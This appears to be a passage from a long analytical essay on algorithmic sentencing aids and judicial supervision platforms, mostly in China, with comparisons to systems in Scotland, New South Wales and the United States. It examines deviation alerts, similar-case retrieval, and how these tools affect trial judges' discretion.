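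The Blavatnik School also mentions a tool called Assistance to Judges, which reportedly suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases and calculates the "accuracy and fairness of sentences". Prosecutors' appeals against sentences reportedly fell by 20 percent between 2020 and 2024 because of it. Prosecutors might appeal less because sentences had become fairer, because judges had moved toward what prosecutors wanted, or for reasons unconnected with the tool. How widely courts use it is also unclear, since the same survey finds no public record of Kazakh courts adopting AI in criminal proceedings as they have in civil ones. Silk Way TV's *Judge’s digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* describes a newer AI assistant that reviews case law and predicts outcomes from similar decisions, which is only the second step of an alert.

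An alert can work without software. American federal judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the range in their sentencing guidelines, and a public body collects the results.

### How much does the judge matter?

The argument for alerts rests on evidence that a defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), looked for this effect in nearly 50,000 judgments from Beijing's lowest-level courts between 2014 and 2020. The judgments covered 340 presiding judges and five offenses: theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and causing a serious traffic accident. Wu included only defendants who went to prison for a fixed term.

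Wu first divided the variation in sentences for each offense into differences between judges and differences among the cases of a single judge. Differences between judges accounted for about 5 percent of the variation for traffic offenses, 6 percent for fraud, 7 percent for robbery, 8 percent for theft and 11 percent for intentional injury. Wu suggests that the judge matters most in injury cases because they involve quarrels, provocation and family disputes, which judges have no objective scale to weigh, whereas the sentence for theft depends largely on the amount of money.

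These percentages are shares of the variation in sentences, not of sentence length, so Wu's illustration of a 10 percent difference as about 4 months on a three-year sentence is misleading. The standard deviation between judges gives a better idea of the size. It was about 4 months for theft, 5 for injury and 11 for fraud. Some of this may come from the cases themselves. Chinese courts are supposed to assign cases mainly at random, but Wu accepts that judges' caseloads still differ, and does not mention adjusting this first calculation for the facts of each case.

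The second calculation does adjust for the facts of each case. Wu's software extracted dozens of facts from the judgments, such as whether a thief entered a home, whether the defendant surrendered voluntarily and whether the victim forgave them. Wu then used a regression to estimate how many months each judge's sentences were above or below what Wu calls the judges' "collective experience", the average for cases with the same recorded facts. Depending on the offense, 22 to 28 percent of judges were outliers at a threshold of one standard deviation from that average, and 6 to 9 percent were at a threshold of two. Wu describes the choice of threshold as a matter of policy that depends on how much discretion the authorities want judges to have.

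This type of threshold measures each judge against the spread of the others, so it would flag the same judges even if every judge moved halfway toward the average and sentencing became far more consistent. A threshold set in months would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide how many months of disagreement are acceptable.

### The case for targeting a few judges

Wu argues that supervisors should leave most judges alone and concentrate on the outliers, especially those who deviate for several offenses. A judge who is unusual only in robbery cases may take a different view of robbery, while one who is severe for all offenses may have a different philosophy of punishment. Under the one-standard-deviation threshold, 73 of the 340 judges were outliers for at least two offenses, 15 for at least three and 5 for at least four. Seven judges were unusually harsh for three or more offenses,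 and three were unusually lenient for three or more.

Much of this overlap could be due to chance. The judges handled between three and four of the five offenses on average, and about a quarter of them were outliers for each. If judges' positions on different offenses were unrelated, 65 to 75 judges would still be outliers for at least two offenses, and Wu found 73. The seven consistently harsh judges are better evidence of a real pattern, because chance alone would produce one to four.

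Small caseloads also make it hard to identify outlying judges. Wu's data had about 85 theft cases per judge but only 11 robbery cases. Robbery sentences vary so much that an average of 11 can be off by as much as 11 months by chance, about as much as judges appear to really differ. For theft, the same error is under 2 months. A list of outliers in robbery may therefore consist largely of judges who happened to get unusual cases.

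Targeting still has an advantage over the usual remedy for inconsistency, tightening the guidelines for everyone. It leaves about nine judges in ten alone if the authorities choose the higher threshold. Wu's conditions are that supervisors publish the method, let experts check it, tell judges that software is monitoring them, allow them to object, and interview an outlier before drawing conclusions. Wu also says the software's result should never be the only basis for a decision about a judge.

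One reason for the interviews is that the presiding judge may not have chosen the sentence. Wu notes that other panel members, the court's adjudication committee or the judge's superiors can influence it. An alert about the judge could then go to the person who asked for the unusual sentence.

### Flagging sentences instead of judges

*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making") tried to detect unusual criminal sentences with neural networks, using 460,486 Chinese judgments from 2018 that covered 62 charges. Wu had to specify which facts counted, but these networks learned to predict the sentence from the text of each judgment. The difference between the predicted and actual sentences measured the deviation.

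To compare charges, the researchers computed an index by dividing the median size of that difference by the median sentence for the charge. If predictions for a crime typically miss by 6 months and the typical sentence is 24 months, the index is 0.25. The index was highest for producing or selling obscene materials for profit, harboring offenders, and misappropriating funds. The researchers took these to be the charges most prone to deviant sentences.

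A high index may mean that judges disagree about a crime, but it may also mean that the network predicts sentences for that crime poorly. The 500 invented thefts would score about 0.11 even though every sentence was right. The networks' input also included the court's reasoning, so a judge who described a defendant as especially dangerous may have raised the predicted sentence along with the actual one. The network would then be least likely to flag judges who wrote their reasons to fit the sentence.

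The researchers had legal experts analyze two representative flagged cases to determine whether the method had identified them correctly. This check can show that the method sometimes finds a sentence that lawyers would question, and why, but not how often the method is right. Even if the two cases had been drawn at random and the experts had confirmed both, a method that was right only 22 percent of the time would pass that test about once in twenty attempts. Two flagged cases also can't show how many bad sentences the method missed. To measure either error rate, experts would have to review a large random sample of flagged and unflagged judgments without knowing which were which.

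### Is an outlier an error?

The main objection to deviation alerts is that an unusual sentence is not necessarily unlawful or unjust. Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("On the Substantive Approach to Standardizing Sentencing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), argues that an accurately predicted sentence need not be just, and worries that technical assistance could turn into technical control. Fan objects that judges have a duty to interpret a rule's purpose in the case before them. Agreement among judges is worth something when each has reasoned well, but Fan calls it merely formal uniformity when they agree because appraisal rewards it.

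Wu anticipates this and asks how a description of what judges do could establish what they ought to do. Wu replies that if two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one serves four months longer because of the judge, nothing about their conduct justifies the difference. The law is little help in finding such cases because nearly all sentences fall within the ranges that the guidelines allow, so comparison with other judges may be the only way to find them.

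This reply is persuasive about patterns but much weaker about single cases. In the invented court, unrecorded facts routinely justify a sentence 2 months above the expected one, so a single gap of that size means nothing. But if one judge averages 2 months above the expected sentence over 100 randomly assigned cases, those unrecorded facts should nearly cancel out. Luck would typically explain only about 0.4 months, so something about the judge is affecting the sentences. This supports occasional statistical reviews of whole caseloads, as Wu proposes, more than it supports an alert that stops a judge in the middle of one case.

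Even a clear pattern does not show who is wrong. Wu gives the example of repeat offenders, whose sentences the guidelines allow judges to increase by 10 to 40 percent. If public safety improves and most judges drift down to 10 percent, Wu argues, a judge who stays at 40 is acting lawfully but out of step with social conditions, and needs correcting. But the first judge to go down to 10 percent did so while colleagues were still at 40, and the software would have flagged that judge too. Whether that judge counts as a reformer or a deviant depends on whether anyone reads the reasons typed into the box. In *Bridging or Widening the Gap?*, a master's thesis on the evaluation of cases in China, Bao (2026) argues more generally that such systems create new norms instead of just enforcing existing ones, and that qualities which are hard to measure, such as legal reasoning, are overlooked.

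## Who decides which past cases count as similar?

A similar-case system retrieves earlier decisions, and the judge draws a conclusion from them. Even if the system makes no prediction or recommendation, whoever configures it can influence that conclusion by choosing which decisions the database holds, how the software measures similarity and how many results the judge sees.

### From the archive to the screen

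A database rarely holds every decision. In England and Wales, judges of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, were meant to complete a survey form for each sentence from 2010 to 2015, but in the final year they completed only 60 percent of the forms. Tata, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland*, point out that such gaps bias the data if judges who return few forms sentence differently from those who return many.

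Clerks or software then turn each judgment into data. A theft judgment might become a list of labels: entered a home, had a previous conviction, confessed, repaid the victim. A fact without a label, such as the thief's illness, cannot affect a search that relies on labels. If the database records only each defendant's most serious offense, a man convicted of one robbery looks the same as a man convicted of a robbery and two assaults.

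The simplest measure of similarity counts shared labels. Suppose all four labels apply to a new theft case. Earlier case A shares all of them except repayment, and the thief received 24 months. Case B shares all of them except previous conviction, and the thief received 15 months. Each shares three labels, so they tie. If the configurer counts a previous conviction double, A scores four points out of five and B scores three, so the judge sees the 24-month sentence first. If repayment counts double, the judge sees the 15-month sentence first.

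Software can also compare whole texts. A language model converts each judgment into a long list of numbers, so that judgments with similar content get similar lists. One common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the products. With only two numbers per case, the new case might be (0.8, 0.6), case A (0.6, 0.8) and case B (1, 0). Case A then scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and case B scores 0.8, so A ranks first. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, none of which stands for a fact such as a confession. This method can pick up details that no label covers, but a lawyer would struggle to tell whether two cases match because of their facts or because two judges like the same phrases.

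Finally, the software ranks the results, perhaps also by date and level of court, and shows the top few. The ranking can affect other decision aids. Zhang and Dou, in *Case Retrieval for Legal Judgment Prediction in Legal Artificial Intelligence*, propose using historical cases to help predict the charge and the prison term. In such a system, changing the comparison set could change the expected sentence, and therefore the deviation alerts.

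### Leaving out three sentences

Suppose a search finds ten earlier sentences of 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 30 months. The median is 19. If the search leaves out the three most lenient, the median rises to 22, even though nobody has instructed the judge and every sentence shown is genuine.

The configurer can get this result without a rule about leniency. If those three thieves had all repaid their victims, putting such cases in a separate category would be enough. A date limit would also work if the three sentences are older than the rest. A configurer with no policy aim could cause the same shift by accident, and the judge would see the same screen.

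How much this matters depends on how closely judges follow the list. If a judge who would choose 17 months unaided moves halfway toward the displayed median, the sentence is 18 months with the full list and 19.5 with the shortened one. If the same judge ignores the list, the sentence is 17 months in both cases.

### When the comparison set narrows

Each new sentence may enter the database and appear in later searches. Suppose ten judges privately favor the ten sentences in the example, and each moves halfway toward the full median of 19 months. Their sentences then run from 15.5 to 24.5 months, so the next comparison set covers half the range of the first. A later judge who favors 12 months will find no recent sentence that short.

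The narrowing stops if the next ten judges hold the same range of opinions and also move halfway, because their sentences again run from 15.5 to 24.5 months. It continues only if judges' own opinions change too, for instance because new judges learn from the database what a theft deserves. The next range is then 17.25 to 21.75 months, and its width halves again each time.

Repeated omissions also change the typical sentence. Suppose the software leaves out the three most lenient sentences in every round, so that judges see a median of 22 months. If the judges' own opinions stay fixed, the median sentence they impose rises from 19 to 20.5 months and stops there. If their opinions shift to match the sentences they impose, the median keeps rising, to 21.25 months and then toward 22. Eventually even the complete record of recent cases would appear to confirm the median that the software shows.

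This feedback works faster when the software favors recent cases, and it may strengthen when software also writes judgments. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese systems that find analogous cases, analyze them and draft judgments. A judgment that software assembles from earlier ones will probably resemble them in wording, so a search that compares texts may rank it highly in later cases.

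The feedback stops if judges ignore the displayed outcomes, or if ordinary decisions never enter the database. Good records of dissent could even widen the range of cases used for comparison. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan for Sentencing Information Systems"), proposes a database that would include judges' reasons for departing from China's sentencing guidelines, so that other judges could debate those reasons and adopt the good ones.

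### China's duty to search

In July 2020 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that requires judges to search for similar past cases in some situations. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a judge must search if there is a proposal to send the case to a meeting of specialized judges or to the court's adjudication committee, if the relevant legal principles are unclear or not yet uniform, or if a court president or division head demands it. A final clause covers "other relevant circumstances". By demanding a search, a superior can signal doubt about a planned decision without proposing a different one.

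The guidance calls cases similar if their basic facts, disputed points or legal questions resemble those of the pending case. It also tells the judge where to look:

1. guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court issues as models for all courts;
2. that court's typical cases, another kind of model, and its own judgments;
3. reference cases and judgments from the provincial high court;
4. judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court.

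A judge who finds a similar case in one category does not have to search the others. Under the guidance, judges should favor decisions from the past three years, except when searching guiding cases. The search order gives authority more weight than frequency, since a judge who finds one relevant guiding case can stop before looking at ordinary judgments, even if hundreds of them conflict with it.

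The judge should "refer to" a similar guiding case unless it conflicts with newer law, but may consider other similar cases. China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), which carries the court system's English summary, uses the stronger word "comply" for guiding cases. In *长三角区域司法案件类案检索机制的实践路径* ("How Yangtze Delta Courts Search for Similar Cases in Practice"), Zhu Chenyang and Hong Dongying (2024) argue that judges must run the search but need not adopt its result, and warn that strict rules would turn searching into a formality.

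If a party cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. If a party cites any other case, the court may respond in another way, such as orally. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) adds that judges record their own search results in a trial report or a separate search report, and that the parties and their lawyers cannot see trial reports. A defendant can therefore offer favorable cases but may be unable to check which ones the judge found.

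Prosecutors in Beijing have a similar duty that favors past practice. The Beijing People's Procuratorate's 2023 guidelines require them to search for similar cases in several situations, including when a planned decision may conflict with earlier final decisions in such cases. Expecting a decision to match the earlier ones does not trigger the duty.

### A database of chosen cases

In February 2024 the Supreme People's Court launched the People's Courts Case Database, which contains edited summaries instead of original judgments. *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) describes how reference cases are selected. Lower courts, universities, other institutions and members of the public can recommend a case. Judges in the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court discuss its use of the law, its reasoning and its "value orientation", and one of the court's leaders approves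 the selection. The court's Research Office then reviews the format and substance with the help of experts. The court can later update or delete a case.

Few cases become reference cases. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People's Court and Administrative Cases* reports 5,216 of them in December 2025. According to China Justice Observer, the courts' general archive, China Judgments Online, has collected over 140 million documents, or about 27,000 for every reference case. The working procedures for the reference case database generally allow no more than two reference cases on the same legal issue. Wininger (2024) translates part of these procedures in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*.

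Two cases can illustrate a rule but are too few to show how widely judges differ. When Finder searched the whole database for "sexual harassment", only three cases came up, and some judges complained to Finder about having too few cases to compare. The Supreme People's Court directly controls which cases are available for comparison, because an ordinary judgment enters the database only if the court selects it. The feedback described above therefore does not operate here either.

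In Wininger's translation, courts at all levels "shall search" the database when hearing a case and decide "with reference to" similar cases in it. This reads like a duty in every case, although Finder describes it as applying when a judge carries out a similar-case search. Judges may draw on a reference case's reasoning but may not use the case as the legal basis for a judgment. If a party relies on a case from the database, the court must respond in the written judgment. Use of the database also counts in judges' performance evaluations, so a judge who disregards it may get a worse evaluation.

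China's top court has been open about wanting influence over lower courts. Du (2019) writes in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* that the court promoted consistency between similar cases to ensure "the effective supervision of trial activities". The court's president, Zhang Jun, has argued that typical cases can guide courts on new problems sooner than formal interpretations, which take longer to write. In *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From Empirical Rationality to Digital Rationality"), Xiao Kai and colleagues (2024), who work at a Shanghai court, propose building a platform around the database of chosen cases that would automatically send similar cases to judges, and adding deviation alerts.

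### Scotland's judges build a system and let it lapse

In the early 1990s the Conservative minister Michael Forsyth wanted mandatory minimum prison sentences for certain crimes. Tata recounts in *Sentencing and penal decision-making* that Scotland's senior judges, worried about their discretion, responded with a plan of their own. In 1993 they asked the University of Strathclyde to help create a Sentencing Information System for the High Court, which tries Scotland's most serious crimes.

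By 2003 the system held about 15,000 sentences from the previous 15 years. A judge could choose which features of a case to match, look at the spread of sentences and read about individual cases. Tata and colleagues explain that the designers dealt with multiple convictions by letting judges search by either the main offense or the defendant's whole course of conduct, because judges said they thought in both ways. Judges did not have to use the system, and it did not recommend sentences.

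In 2003 the university handed the system to the Scottish Court Service, whose managers rejected the training and quality checks the researchers had recommended. Clerks felt less need to enter new cases, the data became unreliable, and judges lost interest. Tata, who worked on the project, thinks the main reason for the system's decline was that it "had fulfilled a tactical role". The threat of legislation had receded, and new senior judges were less enthusiastic than their predecessors. The researchers also wanted the public to be able to use the data. The judges were nervous about this but knew they could not easily refuse forever, and letting the system fade away meant they did not have to decide.

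The criminologist Katja Franko Aas cited the Scottish system as evidence that information technology was eroding judges' discretion. Tata concludes the opposite, that it showed the judiciary could fend off interference. Events support Tata, though "the judiciary" here means mainly the High Court's senior judges, who commissioned the system and had a say in its design. The association representing sheriffs, who hear most Scottish criminal cases, told the Scottish Parliament that something similar would be useful to them, but the senior judges' support had already weakened. When politicians later proposed a sentencing council and new limits on short sentences, one argument against such interference was the lack of systematic information about sentencing.

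Judges owned the Scottish system, which kept power from ministers but gave little of it to the ordinary judge. China's Case Database also belongs to judges, those of the highest court. Unlike Chinese judges, Scottish judges could ignore the system and nobody appraised them on how they used it, which matters more to a trial judge than who owns it.

### New South Wales gives its system a permanent home

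New South Wales has maintained its system longer than any other jurisdiction, according to Tata and colleagues. Cai writes that the state's Judicial Commission, which the Chief Justice chairs, began work on it in 1986. The state had serious inconsistencies in sentencing but opposed guidelines as a remedy, because its legal tradition treats sentencing as a matter of discretion, not formulas. Its judges already compared new cases with old ones, so a database suited their method. For 1990 to 1998 alone, the database held sentencing data on more than 400,000 cases, from magistrates' courts upward. A separate part contains selected cases, including High Court of Australia rulings that bind every Australian court, so judges can distinguish law from statistics.

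Tata and colleagues think that a permanent institution of this kind could keep a new Scottish system alive. It would also permanently control how the system is configured, and its data could serve other purposes. Cai's proposed Chinese database, for example, would help judges, but it would also let policymakers monitor prison terms by region, predict demand for prison places and identify the causes of unusual sentences. Judges could enter information to help their colleagues, and central authorities could use it to supervise them.

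### An American tool that outsiders can check

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, runs a public online tool for judges called *Judiciary Sentencing Information*. It matches cases on three criteria: the main guideline for the offense, the offense level (a measure of seriousness), and the category of criminal history. For drug trafficking, the user also selects the drug. The tool then shows the share of matching defendants who went to prison over the past five years, and the average and median prison terms. The Commission states that these figures are not recommendations.

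By default, the tool's median leaves out defendants who received only probation. *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a critique by the law firm Carlton Fields, shows how much this can change the result. For tax evaders at offense level 17 in the lowest criminal history category, the tool's median was 18 months. Counting probation as zero months lowered it to 12. Both calculations left out defendants who had received reductions for helping prosecutors.

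On its page, the Commission defends the default as suitable for a judge who has already decided on prison, and now describes an optional filter that counts probation as zero. Both medians are correct but measure different things, and a judge still choosing between prison and probation needs the one that includes both kinds of sentence. Which way the figure influences a judge also depends on what else the judge has in mind. Three-quarters of the sentences in this group, and even the higher median, were below the guideline range, so a judge who started from the guidelines might read 18 months as support for leniency.

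The law firm could calculate the second median because the Commission publishes its data, which come from documents the courts submit. Eric Rosen, a defense lawyer, has used the same public files to build a rival tool that covers 805,875 defendants and lets users choose their own comparison set. The Commission still sets the default comparison set on its own tool, but it cannot prevent lawyers from showing a judge results from other sets.

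U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023) describes a two-year experiment that federal courts began in March 2023 to measure the tool's influence. Probation officers in 31 randomly chosen districts put the tool's figures into the reports that judges read before sentencing, while officers in control districts left them out. The judiciary does not appear to have published the results. Judges in the control districts could still look up the figures themselves, so any difference between the groups would probably understate the effect of seeing them.

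### Do similar cases merely inform?

There is a good argument that judges still decide for themselves when they use a decision aid, since most of these systems leave them free to disagree. Judges without one still compare each case with the past cases they happen to remember, which may be fewer and more biased than those a decision aid would show. Learning what colleagues do can also reveal an eccentric habit that a judge had never noticed.

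Binding precedent constrains a judge much more than a list of similar cases does, since the judge must follow a relevant ruling from a higher court. But that court has explained its decision in public, and a lawyer can argue that the facts differ, cite a competing case or ask a higher court to change the rule. A similarity score comes without such reasons, and a lawyer who doesn't know what the judge saw cannot argue against the ranking of cases. The list may therefore be harder to challenge than a precedent, even though it has no legal force.

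Precedent is not fully open either, because which rulings exist depends partly on who could afford to appeal. China's Case Database has some of precedent's advantages, since anyone who registers can read its cases and a court must respond when a party cites one. But outsiders cannot easily learn which cases the Supreme People's Court rejected, and evaluation pressures judges to use the ones it accepted.

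The claim that similar cases only inform judges is most convincing for the American tool, which judges may ignore and lawyers can check against the full data. It is weaker where judges must answer for their use of the system and the parties cannot see the search. In the theft example, a defense lawyer with access to all ten sentences could show the judge the three the software left out, but a lawyer without access might never learn they existed.

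## Have China's court systems moved power away from trial judges?

Before 2014, a Chinese trial judge often needed a superior's approval to issue a judgment. Papagianneas (2023) describes this process in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*. Junior judges decided routine cases, the great majority, but reported harder ones to a presiding judge. A case could then go to a meeting of the whole division, and after that to the adjudication committee, on which the court's leadership sits. A judgment that needed approval was not valid until the court's leaders (its president, vice presidents and division heads) had signed off on it. Outsiders could see little of this process, and it led to widespread corruption and unlawful interference.

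Reforms from 2014 onward took away the leaders' power to approve judgments in cases they had not heard. Trial judges became responsible for life for the quality of their decisions, and leaders who intervened in a case had to record it. According to the empirical studies that Papagianneas reviews, judges gained real autonomy. Lifelong responsibility gave them a reason to resist pressure, and leaders hesitated to intervene because the record might end their careers. Judges had held this autonomy for only a few years when courts began building software to supervise them.

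### Four types of sensitive case

The reform required court leaders to stop approving judgments but also to keep supervising their judges. Many did very little supervising because they feared it might count as unlawful interference. They also worried that judges now had too much power, that decisions were becoming inconsistent, and that they were losing control over sensitive cases.

The Supreme People's Court had reserved four types of case for supervision in 2015:

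1. group disputes that may affect social stability;
2. hard or complex cases that matter widely to the public;
3. cases whose outcome might contradict an earlier ruling by the same court or one above it;
4. cases in which somebody has reported misconduct by the judge.

In these cases a leader may ask the judge to report on progress and the result. A leader who disagrees cannot rewrite the judgment, but must send the case to a meeting of specialized judges, whose advice is not binding, or to the adjudication committee. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court listed more measures, such as reading the file, attending hearings, asking the judge to reconsider, and reporting the case to a higher court. It said that leaders who use these measures within their authority are not interfering. It also allowed them to supervise cases outside the four types where this is "otherwise necessary".

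Because of the third type of case, decision aids can affect who is supervised. A similar-case system or a deviation alert is designed to find planned judgments that conflict with earlier ones, so its output could give a leader grounds to intervene in an otherwise ordinary case.

When the Supreme People's Court explained its 2021 guidance, it complained that some courts had in effect restored the old approval system, while others had applied the four types too broadly. Fan adds that courts have more recently promoted *yuehe*, in which leaders read and check draft judgments, and argues that this reinforces the old hierarchy.

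### Jiangxi's platform finds the cases

A leader can supervise a sensitive case only after learning that it exists. In the southeastern province of Jiangxi, leaders used to depend on the staff who register new cases to tell them. The province's High Court found that staff did this haphazardly and that leaders learned of some cases too late. It built a "Trial e-Management" platform and introduced it in every court in the province. As Papagianneas describes it, a case passes through these steps:

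1. The software reads the digital file of a newly registered case and compares its data with those of other cases.
2. It classifies the case and produces a first analysis and a risk assessment.
3. If the case appears to belong to one of the four types, the platform sends it to a court leader immediately.
4. The leader must choose a supervisory measure on the platform.
5. The platform records the choice.

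The platform also checks for errors and sends warnings at 41 points in the procedure, called "integrity risk nodes". It gathers cases that have gone unresolved for too long and looks for the causes of delay. Higher courts can use the data to appraise judges and their leaders.

The platform also notifies the original judge when a higher court reverses a judgment or sends it back. The judge can agree or object, and the appeal judge can reply to an objection. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to a review committee at the High Court. This gives trial judges a new formal way to defend their decisions, but the High Court acknowledged that they were reluctant to object and that appeal judges disliked it when they did.

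The four-types function changes who knows about a case and how early, but it does not propose an outcome. Trial judges used to have some control over when a superior heard of a difficult dispute. A superior who hears of it on the day it is registered can act before the judge has formed a view.

### Yibin's platform can stop a case

The Intermediate Court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, sits above several district courts. It wrote detailed rules on supervision in 2017 and 2018, then built a platform to enforce them. Its staff drew up separate checklists for criminal, civil and administrative cases, and the software applies them through a decision tree, a chain of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Under the rules, a case is sensitive if, for example, it is a labor dispute with many litigants, it involves a criminal gang, or one of the parties is a government department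 of the same rank as the court.

Suppose 60 workers sue a factory over unpaid wages. The software might identify the case as civil, then as a labor dispute, then as one with many litigants, and flag it. A leader receives the case with the reasons for the flag and must review it. The leader can choose a measure from a list or decline to supervise. The platform records either decision, as well as any failure to respond, so a leader cannot claim never to have seen the warning.

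The platform can also alert the court one level up. Each court sets sensitivity levels for cases in advance, and alerts about the most serious cases go to the higher court immediately. The higher court then decides whether to supervise the case itself or leave that to the lower court.

The platform's most forceful function can freeze a case if the judge misses a deadline or commits another procedural breach. The judge must then report to a leader, who reviews the matter and unfreezes the case. By contrast, a judge can answer a deviation alert without a superior's help, by typing reasons and carrying on.

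Yibin's rules forbid leaders to give oral instructions or change a ruling directly, but allow them to replace the judge or the whole panel "when necessary". A leader might therefore get a different outcome by replacing the judge, and a judge who knows this may rule as the leader wants without being threatened. The rules require a permanent record of such measures, which should make replacement harder to abuse but does not rule out abuse.

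Trial judges can also request supervision themselves with one click. Leaders can refuse these requests, because the court expected some judges to use the button to avoid responsibility for awkward decisions.

### Design is not effect

Papagianneas took both accounts from reports that court officials wrote for other officials. The officials present the platforms as models, and courts in Beijing, Hebei, Zhejiang and Xiamen have built similar ones, so the reports are good evidence of what China's judiciary wants from software. They do not show how often leaders acted on a flag, what leaders asked judges to do, or whether any judgment was different as a result, and Papagianneas makes no claim about these effects.

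There is an incentive in such reports to describe a system that nobody can escape, but Jiangxi's High Court acknowledged that some local courts made little use of its platform. That admission deserves more weight than the general praise because the court had nothing to gain from admitting this.

Yibin's decision tree would allow a better test. If its checklist counted ten or more litigants as "many", researchers could compare judgments in disputes with nine litigants and with ten, before and after the platform was introduced, much as Albright compared bail decisions on either side of Kentucky's cut-off. No such study of the Chinese platforms appears to exist.

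### A judge who may be under observation

Fan offers a theory of how the platforms could affect judges even if leaders rarely intervene. In the past, leaders supervised judges by approving judgments beforehand or appraising the judges' work afterward. Both methods relied on documents that the judge had finished writing. Now judge and supervisor work on the same platform, and the judge cannot tell whether the supervisor is looking. The supervisor can check at any moment which cases the judge has, what stage each has reached, and how far the judge has strayed from the expected standard.

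Fan compares this to the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could see every cell but prisoners could not tell whether they were being watched. Michel Foucault later argued that people in such a position begin to police themselves. Chinese courts promote "silent" supervision, in which the software stays invisible until a judge breaks a rule or seems likely to. The software still keeps a record, so judges who know this are not reassured when it is silent.

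The number of checkpoints varies by court. Fan reports that Shanghai's courts use a system with 23 points for one kind of warning, while the Taizhou Intermediate Court tracks 60 risk indicators and colors its warnings red, yellow or blue. Some of the steps that courts standardize in this way require judgment, such as deciding whether to combine two cases or whether a judge should withdraw.

People other than a judge's superiors can also watch the judge's work, because courts stream many hearings online and publish data from which researchers and companies can build profiles of individual judges. Fan concludes that power over judges has no single center. Many parties can watch judges, but the power to impose consequences is less widely spread, because a member of the public who dislikes a ruling can complain, while the judge's superiors write the appraisal.

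Fan bases the argument on a reading of policy documents and uses no interviews with judges. Self-policing is also hard to detect, since a judge who has absorbed the standard makes decisions that need no correction. The theory would gain support if judges in courts that introduced continuous monitoring earlier decided cases differently from judges in courts that introduced it later.

### What fieldwork adds

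Papagianneas describes platforms that single out sensitive cases. Luo (2026) goes further in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, using court documents and fieldwork to argue that the Communist Party sees judges' discretion as a political risk in routine cases too. One provincial high court described the change in supervision to Luo as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

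Luo identifies three tools that restrict routine decisions. The first is a mandatory search for similar cases, in which court authorities often define what counts as similar. The second is deviation alerts, which flag drafts that depart from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose corrections. Judges must justify the departure to the court's leaders before proceeding, which in Luo's view creates a presumption against independent reasoning. The third is experimental systems that draft whole judgments from templates, including the facts, the reasoning and the verdict. Judges at a court in Jiangsu province called the result "multiple-choice justice" because they had little room to add their own views.

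If Luo is right about the alerts, a judge in such a court has less freedom than the 2014 reforms were meant to give. Leaders no longer sign every judgment, but a judge who wants to depart from the expected result must persuade them first. Leaders would therefore still approve some judgments, and the software would determine which ones.

Luo's short account does not state how many judges or courts the fieldwork covered, so we cannot tell from it how common this is. Basic similar-case software, at least, is nearly universal. By the end of 2021, according to official figures cited by Fan, the systems of 3,256 Chinese courts could automatically send judges similar cases. But Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* ("Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI and Its Regulation"), reports that many lower-court judges complained in conversation that the systems were unintelligent and unpleasant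 to use, and that some therefore refused to use them. Language models may since have resolved some of these complaints.

### Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai

Some of the only figures on how judges respond to AI-supported recommendations come from Shanghai, where the "206" system assists prosecutors and judges throughout a criminal case. According to Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), a prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the software returns similar cases and a sentence predicted from more than 50 variables. The prosecutor then recommends a sentence to the judge. Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8 percent of the recommendations made with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without it.

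The difference of 10.2 percentage points could mean that judges defer to recommendations made with the software's help, but it could also arise without any change in judges' behavior. Suppose a judge would give a certain thief 12 months whatever the prosecutor recommends. If a prosecutor working without the software asks for 15 months, the judge rejects the recommendation. If the prosecutor sees the software's prediction and asks for 12, the judge accepts. The acceptance rate rises, but the thief serves the same sentence and the judge has lost no power. Because the software learned from past verdicts, good predictions should bring prosecutors' recommendations closer to the sentences judges would give anyway.

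The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. For example, judges might accept 80 percent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 percent in difficult ones, with or without AI. If 86 percent of the AI-assisted cases and 52 percent of the others were simple, the acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8 and 65.6 percent. The same imbalance might partly explain why cases with AI support took 23 percent less time. Wu and Lin's summary gives no sample size and mentions no adjustment for case difficulty.

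To find out whether the software influences judges, researchers would have to compare the sentences judges impose, ideally after randomly assigning cases to prosecutors with and without the system. Even if the software did influence them, judges would appear to have more than negligible freedom, since they rejected almost a quarter of the AI-assisted recommendations.

In Wu and Lin's account, power shifts most clearly to prosecutors. About 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which defendants accept guilt in return for leniency. A prosecutor can show a defendant that the software predicts three to five years and offer the lower end of that range in return for a guilty plea. Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that a prosecutor has used it. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors struggled to depart from the predicted sentence once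 they had seen it. By the time the case reaches the judge, the software may already have influenced both the prosecutor's recommendation and the defendant's decision to accept it.

### Must every Chinese judge consult AI?

In 2022 EurAsian Times reported that China's new system required judges to consult AI on every case and to explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If that were true, every Chinese judge would have to explain rejecting the AI's advice but not following it, and it would be much easier to tell whether software constrains them.

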